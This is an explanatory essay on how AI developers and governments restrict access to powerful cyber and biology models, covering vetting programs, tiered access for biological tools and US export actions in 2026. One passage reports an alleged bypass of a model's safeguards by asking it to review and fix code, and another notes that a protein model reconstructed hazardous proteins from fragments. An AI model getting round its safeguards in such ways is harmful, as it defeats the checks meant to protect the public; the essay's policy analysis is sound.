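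The program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. With Daybreak Blue, certain models refuse less often when customers do tasks such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, such as penetration testing, in which an organisation has people try to break into its systems to find weak points. Red customers also get models made specially for security work. OpenAI accepts individuals for Blue but, with rare exceptions, only organisations for Red.

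Blue customers get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra they have the same safeguards as the public. They need Red approval to have those safeguards reduced, and a further approval on top of Red to use GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models.

An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key to sign in. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. They fill in a form, and Persona, a verification company, collects the information needed to check the business. OpenAI itself then assesses whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, considering the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

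After approval, an administrator must still turn Daybreak on for particular employees or projects. Red customers must use single sign-on, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. These rules protect more against someone who steals an approved engineer's password than against misuse by the engineer.

Customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not offer it to their own clients. Joining doesn't entitle them to *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which a provider keeps no record of prompts and answers. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

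### OpenAI's biology programs

OpenAI places more responsibility on the customer in biology. To join the program described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must prove its identity and show that its research fits its institutional mission. It can then use OpenAI's general models for the activities in its approved application. Permitted activities range from vaccine development and genomics to supervised teaching.

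The organisation must also promise to control its staff. It needs channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. A named person must be responsible for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might abuse their position. If the organisation suspects misuse or unauthorised access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If a third party makes a claim over a use that broke the terms, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs.

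A university or drug company knows its employees far better than OpenAI does, so asking it to supervise them makes sense. But this works only if the institution keeps its promises, and OpenAI would find it hard to tell from outside whether the person in charge of insider threats was doing much. The 24-hour rule also depends on the customer noticing the problem and admitting it. An institution that expects to lose its access if it reports an employee has some reason to investigate slowly.

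GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life scientists, has stricter conditions. At its launch in April 2026, only selected business customers in the United States could apply. Early users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

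The model now comes in two tiers, each needing its own approval, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, while Rosalind Research supports more advanced biology and includes a newer model. Organisations seeking Research access go through a more demanding review. Once approved, they get a more capable model and OpenAI monitors them less strictly than Discovery users, so a mistake in that review would matter more.

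Laboratories at US universities have a separate academic plan. The lead scientist applies and manages the lab's access, which doesn't include the API. Both tiers allow only internal use of the model, so a company can't build a public product on it.

### Anthropic's Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

In April 2026, Anthropic began with something close to denying access by default. The first 50 or so members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, were to use Mythos Preview to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

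In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got the model. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so many that checking and repairing them had become harder than finding them.

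This is a selection by importance, and it left out nearly everyone who does security work for a living. Anthropic had a separate Cyber Verification Program for them, but until October it covered less capable models and had a single level of access. The company then opened the program's Mythos models to applicants at three levels and announced that Glasswing members would move to the highest one. Anthropic sets these terms:

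| Level | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Main evidence | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity or business check and a description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Proof of expertise, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw | 75 | Two weeks |
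| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow | 25 | None |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams. A small firm without such a credential must have been a registered business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, publish information about its services, and supply a recent client reference or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

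Anthropic checks the organisation and its team closely, but it doesn't examine each test. An in-house testing team must confirm that somebody with authority over the target system approves every test in advance. Anthropic relies on this confirmation, much as OpenAI relies on biology customers to supervise their own researchers. Some activities are prohibited at every level, including extortion, the mass destruction of data and any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. The US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access.

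Anthropic will consider letting customers sell security services based on the model if the customer's staff operate it and clients see only finished work. It will also consider defensive products whose users can't direct the model themselves, but it doesn't yet accept products that let outsiders write their own prompts. OpenAI made a similar distinction with GPT-3, when it would consider a mathematics tutor but not an open-ended chatbot.

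Anthropic normally requires everyone in the program to let it retain data and, by default, to allow human review of whatever its automated systems flag. But organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption if they use the program internally. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, doesn't yet support the human review, so only those exempt organisations can join there for now.

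Some customers may have good reasons for wanting this exemption, since a bank's prompts could reveal where its systems are weak. Still, it takes away part of what makes developers good at checking their users. A classifier can block a dangerous request as it arrives, but without stored records, nobody at Anthropic can look for patterns across a month of requests. The company is preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which it would run automated monitoring on prompts and answers that stay in the customer's own storage.

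Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets vetted researchers use Mythos 5.2 for professional biology that the public Fable models block. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company set up this access in partnership with the US government.

### Who checks the developer

In 2024, a developer could restrict a dangerous model to "trusted" users without explaining how it chose them. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) described such decisions as ad hoc and opaque. It pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned trusted parties but gave no criteria for them. Kembery and Reed wanted every leading developer to publish a *responsible access policy*, which would explain how the developer decides who gets which kind of access and commit it in advance to conditions for granting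 or withdrawing access.

They proposed a grid of decisions. Its rows would be groups of users, from governments and trusted auditors to researchers and the public, and its columns would be forms of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. The developer would mark each square to show whether the evidence suggested that giving that group that form of access was safe and beneficial, suggested that it was undesirable, or was still too thin to decide. An outsider who disagreed could then point to a square and ask for the evidence behind it.

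Anthropic's current terms meet some of this demand. Before applying, a testing firm can find out what it needs to show, although meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI lists the factors it considers for Daybreak but doesn't say how it weighs them. Neither company has limited its own power to withdraw access in the way Kembery and Reed recommend. Anthropic can narrow or end a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI's biology terms give OpenAI even wider discretion.

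The companies' terms for these programs also don't include approval rates or the number of approved users they have caught misusing a model. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a two-day check turns away one applicant in a hundred or one in two. Glasswing partners found 10,000 flaws, which is good evidence that vetted defenders can put a powerful model to use. But it doesn't show how well the vetting works, because partners such as Apple and the Linux Foundation were always unlikely to use the model for crime.

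Secrecy is harder to accept because the developers have a stake in the outcome. Kembery and Reed observe that a company might prefer a looser policy because it brings in more paying customers, even if it also helps malicious ones. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios noted that selective access lets the companies both limit who has dangerous tools and make money from them. A security firm that Anthropic turns down may lose business to one it accepts.

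Some of these incentives favour strict checks. A serious attack using an approved account would embarrass the company that approved it, and might bring regulation. OpenAI also tells customers that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee Daybreak access. A company could easily be too strict and turn away small applicants who bring in little money and take time to assess.

Shevlane accepts that hosted access concentrates power in developers, but doubts that giving everyone the model would spread that power. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how anyone else uses it. And some tools mainly help people who already have authority. Employees can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor their boss, even if it is freely available.

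Shevlane would rather keep the developer's controls but let somebody else set the rules. Governments could set them, as they do when they ban alcohol sales to children and leave shopkeepers to check ages. Or independent experts could decide who may use which capabilities on a shared platform that hosts models from many developers, which would also help university laboratories that can't afford to vet users themselves. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run such large security projects, but for now it has kept the program and expanded it.

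## The case for scientific communities setting tiers of access to biological tools

OpenAI has staff who review the organisations that apply for GPT-Rosalind, but most AI models in biology come from places where nobody reviews applicants. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that universities produced the vast majority. An academic group typically publishes a model along with a paper, and the people who built it may have left within a few years.

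Alternatively, developers, funders, journals and hosting platforms in the life sciences could share the work by agreeing on how risky each kind of tool is and what people must show before they can use it. Biologists already restrict some data this way. To use GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, researchers register with an institutional email address. UK Biobank, which holds people's genetic and health data, has a committee that checks whether applicants are genuine researchers. Carter and Butchello (2026) extend the practice to AI models in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which they wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

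### Models that cannot refuse

A *biological AI tool* is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to make predictions or designs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 can design new proteins, including a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, can generate long DNA sequences.

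Developers can train a chat model to decline certain requests because users explain what they want in words. Someone using a protein model may enter only an amino acid sequence and get back a structure or a score. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that refusal training assumes a model that can represent what the user intends. Most protein and genome models have no representation of the user's intent.

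A provider could filter a model's inputs and outputs, which works best when a sequence closely resembles a known toxin. But *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a filter may miss new threats. It proposes checking customers instead, in three tiers modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. Developers can also remove dangerous sequences from the training data. EvolutionaryScale did this with ESM3, but when testers gave the model fragments of known hazardous proteins, it often reconstructed the rest.

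That makes checks outside the model more important. Chan and colleagues consider access control the most consequential safeguard, because the others depend on the developer keeping the weights private. Rules written for chat models don't help much with biological tools. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that these tools take less computing power to train and that developers often release them openly. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs for biology models still use about a hundredth of the computing power that goes into leading language models.

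### Four levels of risk

Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels and pair each level with a kind of user. The required user also depends on whether people download the full model or use it on somebody else's computers:

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
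| 2 (low) | A general model of proteins or genomes from many species, with no laboratory validation | Legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Learned from the genomes of dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory data on what different variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

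From level 2 upwards, hosting lowers the requirement by one step, because the host can watch for unusual numbers or patterns of queries.

The checks build on one another:

- **Legitimate users.** An automated system confirms an email address or phone number. The developer or platform then checks that the person belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in these tools. An institutional email address may be enough, and a less familiar group can point to its website.
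- **A reason to need the tool.** Somebody calls the applicant or looks at a government ID, then checks for a link to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or a job at a company with a relevant mission. If a training course on preventing misuse exists, the applicant completes it.
- **A specific project.** The applicant shows documents such as a grant award or evidence that their institution oversees the work. The reviewer can also ask a colleague who knows about the project.

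Even the last set of requirements is lighter than what DNA synthesis firms often ask of customers who order risky sequences. Carter and Butchello think this is reasonable because a design on a computer has not yet been made into anything physical. They also treat the lists as guidance, so a reviewer may accept a good explanation from someone without the usual credentials.

Deciding on a tool's level takes more judgement. The framework lists eight categories of tool and ways someone might misuse each, such as making a toxin more harmful or predicting which mutations would help a virus spread between species. Three features can raise a tool's level: training on new experimental data, the ability to produce designs very different from anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms. The framework gives no formula for combining these features, so two careful developers could easily put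 the same model at different levels.

A model's level can also change after release. One reason to put a general genome model at level 2 was that nobody had shown in a laboratory that its designs work. Researchers have since used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses were viable. Those viruses don't infect people, but a similar result with a more worrying organism would be a reason to raise a model's level. A host could then tighten its checks, but they wouldn't apply to copies people had already downloaded.

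Restricting the weights may not be enough either, because if the code and training data are public, a competent person with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses NTI's tiers for tools alongside a proposal in the journal *Science* to govern access to the data itself. One of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed described a biological tool as simply a condensed form of its training data. Epoch AI found 38 models trained on data from GISAID. If any of these models' weights are public, people can download a condensed version of data they would otherwise have to register to see.

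### One gene-therapy model, downloaded and hosted

The level 3 example in the table involves adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to carry replacement genes into patients' cells. Many people have already been exposed to the virus and have antibodies that can block the treatment. A model that designs versions their immune systems don't recognise could make more of these patients treatable. Someone building a weapon would also want a virus that evades immunity, but this model probably wouldn't work on other viruses, which is why it isn't at level 4.

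Suppose a doctoral student in a gene-therapy laboratory wants to download the model. The developer confirms the student's university address and affiliation, then arranges a video call. The student has no publications yet, so the developer accepts an explanation of how the model fits the laboratory's work. This level of access doesn't require proof of a grant.

The licence should forbid passing the model on, and Carter and Butchello suggest asking for a signature, which people may take more seriously than clicking a box. After that the student can examine the model, retrain it and run it as often as the laboratory's computers allow. The developer sees none of this, and so wouldn't know if the student trained the model on a different virus, in which case the main reason for placing it at level 3 might no longer hold.

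With a hosted version, the student could register with a university address and start without the call. The host would see the queries, so it could block the output and ask why if the student began submitting sequences from a dangerous virus.

The student faces less checking beforehand in return for more supervision afterwards. That is fair if the supervision works, but Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped. Hosting also protects the model but not its results, so a user who got a harmful design from an ordinary-looking query could save it before anyone noticed.

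### What shared platforms could offer

For many scientists, a hosted tool is more useful than an open one. A hospital laboratory might be free to download a model but have no suitable computer and nobody who can get the code running. A website with a simple form would serve it better, even if the staff had to register first. The best argument for the framework is therefore that some security measures would also widen access. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed pointed to Galaxy, a public service that already gives biologists access to data-analysis tools in this way.

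A shared platform would also spare small laboratories most of the administration. A group that had built a protein model would hand it to the platform, which would run the servers, check the users, write the licence and watch for strange queries. A user could pass the checks once and then use dozens of tools. Reviewers would read project plans only for downloads at level 4, where Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools, so they would have far less work than an independent board that read every proposal.

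Some communities already know much of what a reviewer would ask. A funder, for example, has read its grantees' proposals and knows where they work, so it can vouch for them more easily than a company that doesn't know them. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools. For lower-risk tools, an independent platform could attract users by presenting similar models side by side, with tutorials and performance tests for each.

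The advantage over downloads may be shrinking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes AI agents that plan, use outside tools and carry out complex workflows on their own. A biologist who couldn't install a model in 2023 may now be able to get an agent to do it, although the laboratory still needs the hardware. The same agents could help someone with bad intentions and little training, which strengthens the case for restricting downloads of the riskiest tools.

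Many researchers also need to build on a model, not just query it. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, and 58 of them started from the ESM-2 family of protein models. A platform without fine-tuning would have hindered work like this.

It is also unclear who would run the platform. Hosting many models would be expensive, and if a US government laboratory did it, some foreign scientists might find it hard to take part. One person told Carter and Butchello that scientists might hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Others worried about bias against less established institutions, and one wanted a human to read applications for that reason.

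### What six organisations found

Carter and Butchello also interviewed people at six organisations that had restricted access to biological data or tools, or were considering it. Money was a problem mainly for the small ones. One small international organisation had built a tool that disguises the sequences of dangerous proteins, to test whether DNA synthesis firms would still catch them. It wanted to share the results with other researchers, but expected to need staff time to verify each user and possibly to pay legal fees for the agreements. Two US national laboratories already had the computers they needed, and neither reported trouble paying for access controls. One of the two requires outsiders to work on site under supervision when they use its most sensitive systems, which feed laboratory results back into generative models.

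Most of the organisations had to work out for themselves how dangerous their tools were. The laboratory with the supervised visits brought in biosecurity experts, but they had no established method to follow. The other group's government sponsor told it to restrict its model, which predicts how epidemics would spread through the US population. The group thought the decision would have been much harder without that instruction.

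A small foundation that shares datasets for training biological models found that no single licence agreement suited all its contributors, and it spent considerable time and legal fees on a solution. Biological AI tools have no standard licences, and several organisations asked for templates.

A more basic conflict is that most journals and many funders require authors to release their data and tools. The group with the epidemic model doesn't let even government agencies run it. Instead, its staff run the scenarios an agency requests and brief it on the results. This protects the model, but few journals will publish findings from a model that nobody else can inspect.

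*Science* made an exception in October 2025 when it published a study showing that AI-redesigned proteins could get past DNA synthesis firms' screening. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science arranged tiered access to the study's riskier data and tools. So a leading journal can accept limits on who gets a study's materials, at least when the paper is entirely about a security weakness.

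These interviews are better evidence of how hard it is to manage access than of whether doing so improves safety. Three of the six organisations were still working out their rules. The foundation restricted its datasets mainly so that the contributors could publish first, and it had dealt mostly with people it already knew. None of the six accounts includes the number of applicants refused or information on whether approved users misused anything.

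### How developers release their tools now

When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a hosted service. About six months later, in November, the company began giving the weights to academics who asked for them. Anyone can still use the hosted version, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can get the weights. Also in November 2024, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a comparable model whose code and weights were open to everyone, including companies.

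AlphaFold 3's rules look similar to NTI's matrix, but they separate commercial users from non-commercial ones. A student can get the weights, while a drug company with excellent security can't. AlphaFold 3 does much the same work as NTI's example of a very low-risk tool, so it might need no restrictions under NTI's tiers.

EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an API and lets academic researchers download a smaller version, ESM3-open. The company left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of ESM3-open's training data. This is closer to what Carter and Butchello have in mind, because the company limited the capabilities of the version it would have less control over.

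Few developers seem to match access to risk like this. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published a *Global Risk Index* of biological AI tools. Chan and colleagues report that it identified 1,107 tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The index examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, it rated 13 of these "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case assessment). Several of the Red tools had capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity.

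Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, but the rating itself took account of how available a tool was as well as what it could do. Stronger evidence is that the index found no correlation between a tool's dangerous capabilities and how easily people could get it. If developers were restricting their riskiest tools, the more dangerous ones should have been harder to get.

RAND is developing a calculator that would let developers enter a model's characteristics and get an estimate of its risk. This could reduce the guesswork that the six organisations described, although developers will still be assessing their own models.

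Another often-cited figure is that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. It comes from *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, where Villalobos and Atanasov wrote in 2025 that fewer than 3% of over 360 models had any. They counted filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards, and noted that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more.

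Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* says the dataset behind the 3% figure includes models trained on almost any biological data, including images of cells, and isn't exhaustive. Most such models may not need safeguards, so the 97% without them weren't necessarily dangerous. NTI's framework would leave everything at level 1 open.

Epoch AI's larger survey gives a similar result. It found documented safeguards for 3.2% of its 1,196 models, but more than half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models. Among the other models surveyed, the share was 1.4%. Only 3.8% of all the models were available solely through an API, the arrangement that NTI's lower requirements depend on.

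NTI's framework is still voluntary, and there is little sign of anyone implementing it. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson wrote in *BioFirewall* (August 2026) that they knew of no published system before theirs that put NTI's proposed safeguards into practice. A laboratory that ignores the tiers can still publish its model and gain citations, often in a journal that requires open release. Funders and journals could change that by requiring tiered access for grants or publication. For now, Carter and Butchello ask funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow the tiers, and would leave stronger incentives until tiered access is more common.

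## The case for governments deciding who may use a model

Governments can make rules that bind everyone, whereas laboratories are not legally required to follow NTI's tiers and an AI company can loosen its own vetting at any time. The public can also suffer more than the company when a review goes wrong. If an approved customer uses a model to shut down a power grid, the company loses some of its reputation and perhaps some money, but many more people are left without electricity. Governments are already responsible for protecting people from such attacks, and voters can remove a government that does this badly.

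Governments also know things that companies don't. Suppose a security firm applies to use a powerful model. It has genuine registration papers, certified testers and a good client reference, but an intelligence agency knows that a foreign military pays its owner. The developer's reviewers would see a strong application and would not know that the firm was a front, and the agency might be unable to share its evidence with them without exposing a source. A government that reviewed applications to every developer could also stop a customer banned by one from moving to another.

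Government officials, unlike companies selling access, earn nothing by approving a customer. They can also direct a model to places that need it but can't pay much. Companies might even welcome a common rule, because strict companies would no longer lose business to lax ones.

The United States tried several versions of this in 2026, some of them within days of each other.

### The June executive order

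President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests for how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities matter for this decision, so a model's knowledge of biological viruses wouldn't bring it under the order.

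A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen critical systems. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

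The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a review before public release. If those partners then had exclusive access for a month, the public might wait 60 days after officials first saw the model.

All of this is voluntary. The order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing models at all and called such oversight "government overreach".

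### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received a letter at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, three days after it launched Fable 5. From then on, Anthropic needed an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

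Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. If it had already verified its customers' citizenship, it could have kept serving Americans. Even if a government writes a precise rule about who may use a model, the provider can't apply it precisely without knowing which users it covers.

The letter didn't explain the security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards. The bypass supposedly gave users its full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

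Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said the government had evaluated the risk of spreading the model and had not acted on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said it was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department.

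Anthropic described the evidence very differently. It understood the bypass to consist of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic said no provider can prevent every narrow bypass, so recalling a model over one would halt almost all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every provider.

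Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, agreed. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody" in his industry believed the action had a factual basis.

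Both critics had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic wanted its product back, and Stamos works for a company that sells AI security. But they made specific claims that another expert could test, while the government didn't publish the assessment that Kessler described. Officials may have had classified evidence that would have changed Stamos's mind, or they may have misread an ordinary demonstration. Outsiders can't tell which, because of the same secrecy that allows a government to act on intelligence.

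Officials had some reason to be nervous, because Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was good at finding flaws that criminals could exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had in effect told Washington in April that the company had built a cyber weapon. Sacks thought there was "some truth" in the warning.

The choice of legal tool made mistakes more likely. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Kessler said that a letter like the one to Anthropic doesn't need their formal approval and that this one had not gone through an interagency review. Skipping the review saves time in an emergency but leaves fewer people to notice a weak case. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major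 policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules for all of them.

Despite its objection, Anthropic believes the government should be able to block an unsafe model, provided that a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. This makes some sense if the main concern was who had the model, since Mythos 5 went to a few known defenders and Fable 5 to the public. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on 30 June, Commerce told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls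 on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned more slowly. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 was at first available only to selected US organisations that the government had approved, and Anthropic was to coordinate with officials before readmitting the other members of Project Glasswing.

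### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without a directive. On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, it announced that the administration had asked it to do so. About 20 customers, which OpenAI didn't name, could use the model. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. But the company acknowledged that people might find unexpected dangers, especially if they combined the model with other tools.

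OpenAI accepted the limit as a short step towards a wider release "in the coming weeks", but said that this kind of government access process shouldn't become "the long-term default". AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who complained that the administration was choosing users company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight."

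It isn't entirely clear who chose the 20. News reports said the administration had approved these customers, while OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Officials who receive a list may only be learning who has the model, but if they can remove names, they are deciding who may use it.

In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of that story, relies on two people familiar with the matter. It also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases.

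A company could in theory have refused OpenAI's arrangement, but Anthropic had lost both its models two weeks earlier. When Representative Ami Bera later asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they don't follow the order's pathway. A developer that volunteers under those conditions is acting at least partly to avoid a penalty.

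The limit on Sol was temporary. By November, the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, with its standard safeguards.

### The trusted partner list

At the start of August, officials finished the framework promised in the June order and presented it to companies at the White House, and those that attended agreed to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

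Some of this secrecy comes from the order, which makes the tests classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but an official told Axios that this didn't mean the government would share it with everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios also pointed out that companies that weren't invited and allied governments outside the process would have to guess how the framework worked (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

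One detail of the review became public when *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. The secrecy still affected developers of those models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted in September that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and that groups from the left and the right wanted it to publish the framework.

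A place on the list of partners had become valuable by then. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", because members get the most advanced models before the public. A bank that gets a model a month before its attackers do can repair its software in time. But the administration hadn't explained how a company could qualify, so a rival bank left off the list couldn't find out what it should have done differently.

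Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is more open than this, since testing firms can read the evidence requirements before they apply. A government's silence also does more damage than a company's, because a firm missing from the government's list might have to wait for access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while a firm that only OpenAI turns away can still try Anthropic.

The administration doesn't appear to have published the framework or the criteria since. Its attention has moved to the developers. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits, and Trump said he would create a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan,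 2026) reported that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies also set January dates for standards on controlling their models and for reviews by their boards.

Audits may show whether a company secures its models properly, but they don't determine which customers it can serve. For now, companies mostly decide that themselves, although the government is involved in some of Anthropic's access programs.

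### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce based its June letter on a new legal theory that a later administration could reuse. US export rules cover technology as well as goods. They also cover a *deemed export*, in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national. The law treats this as an export to that person's country.

If Mythos 5 counted as controlled technology, an engineer in California who gave its weights to a French colleague would probably be making a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the same is true when the colleague only types a question and reads the answer. The user never sees the weights or source code, and under BIS's rules, potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. BIS also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of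 cloud software as outside export control. Mayer Brown notes that Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers think BIS doesn't have that power yet.

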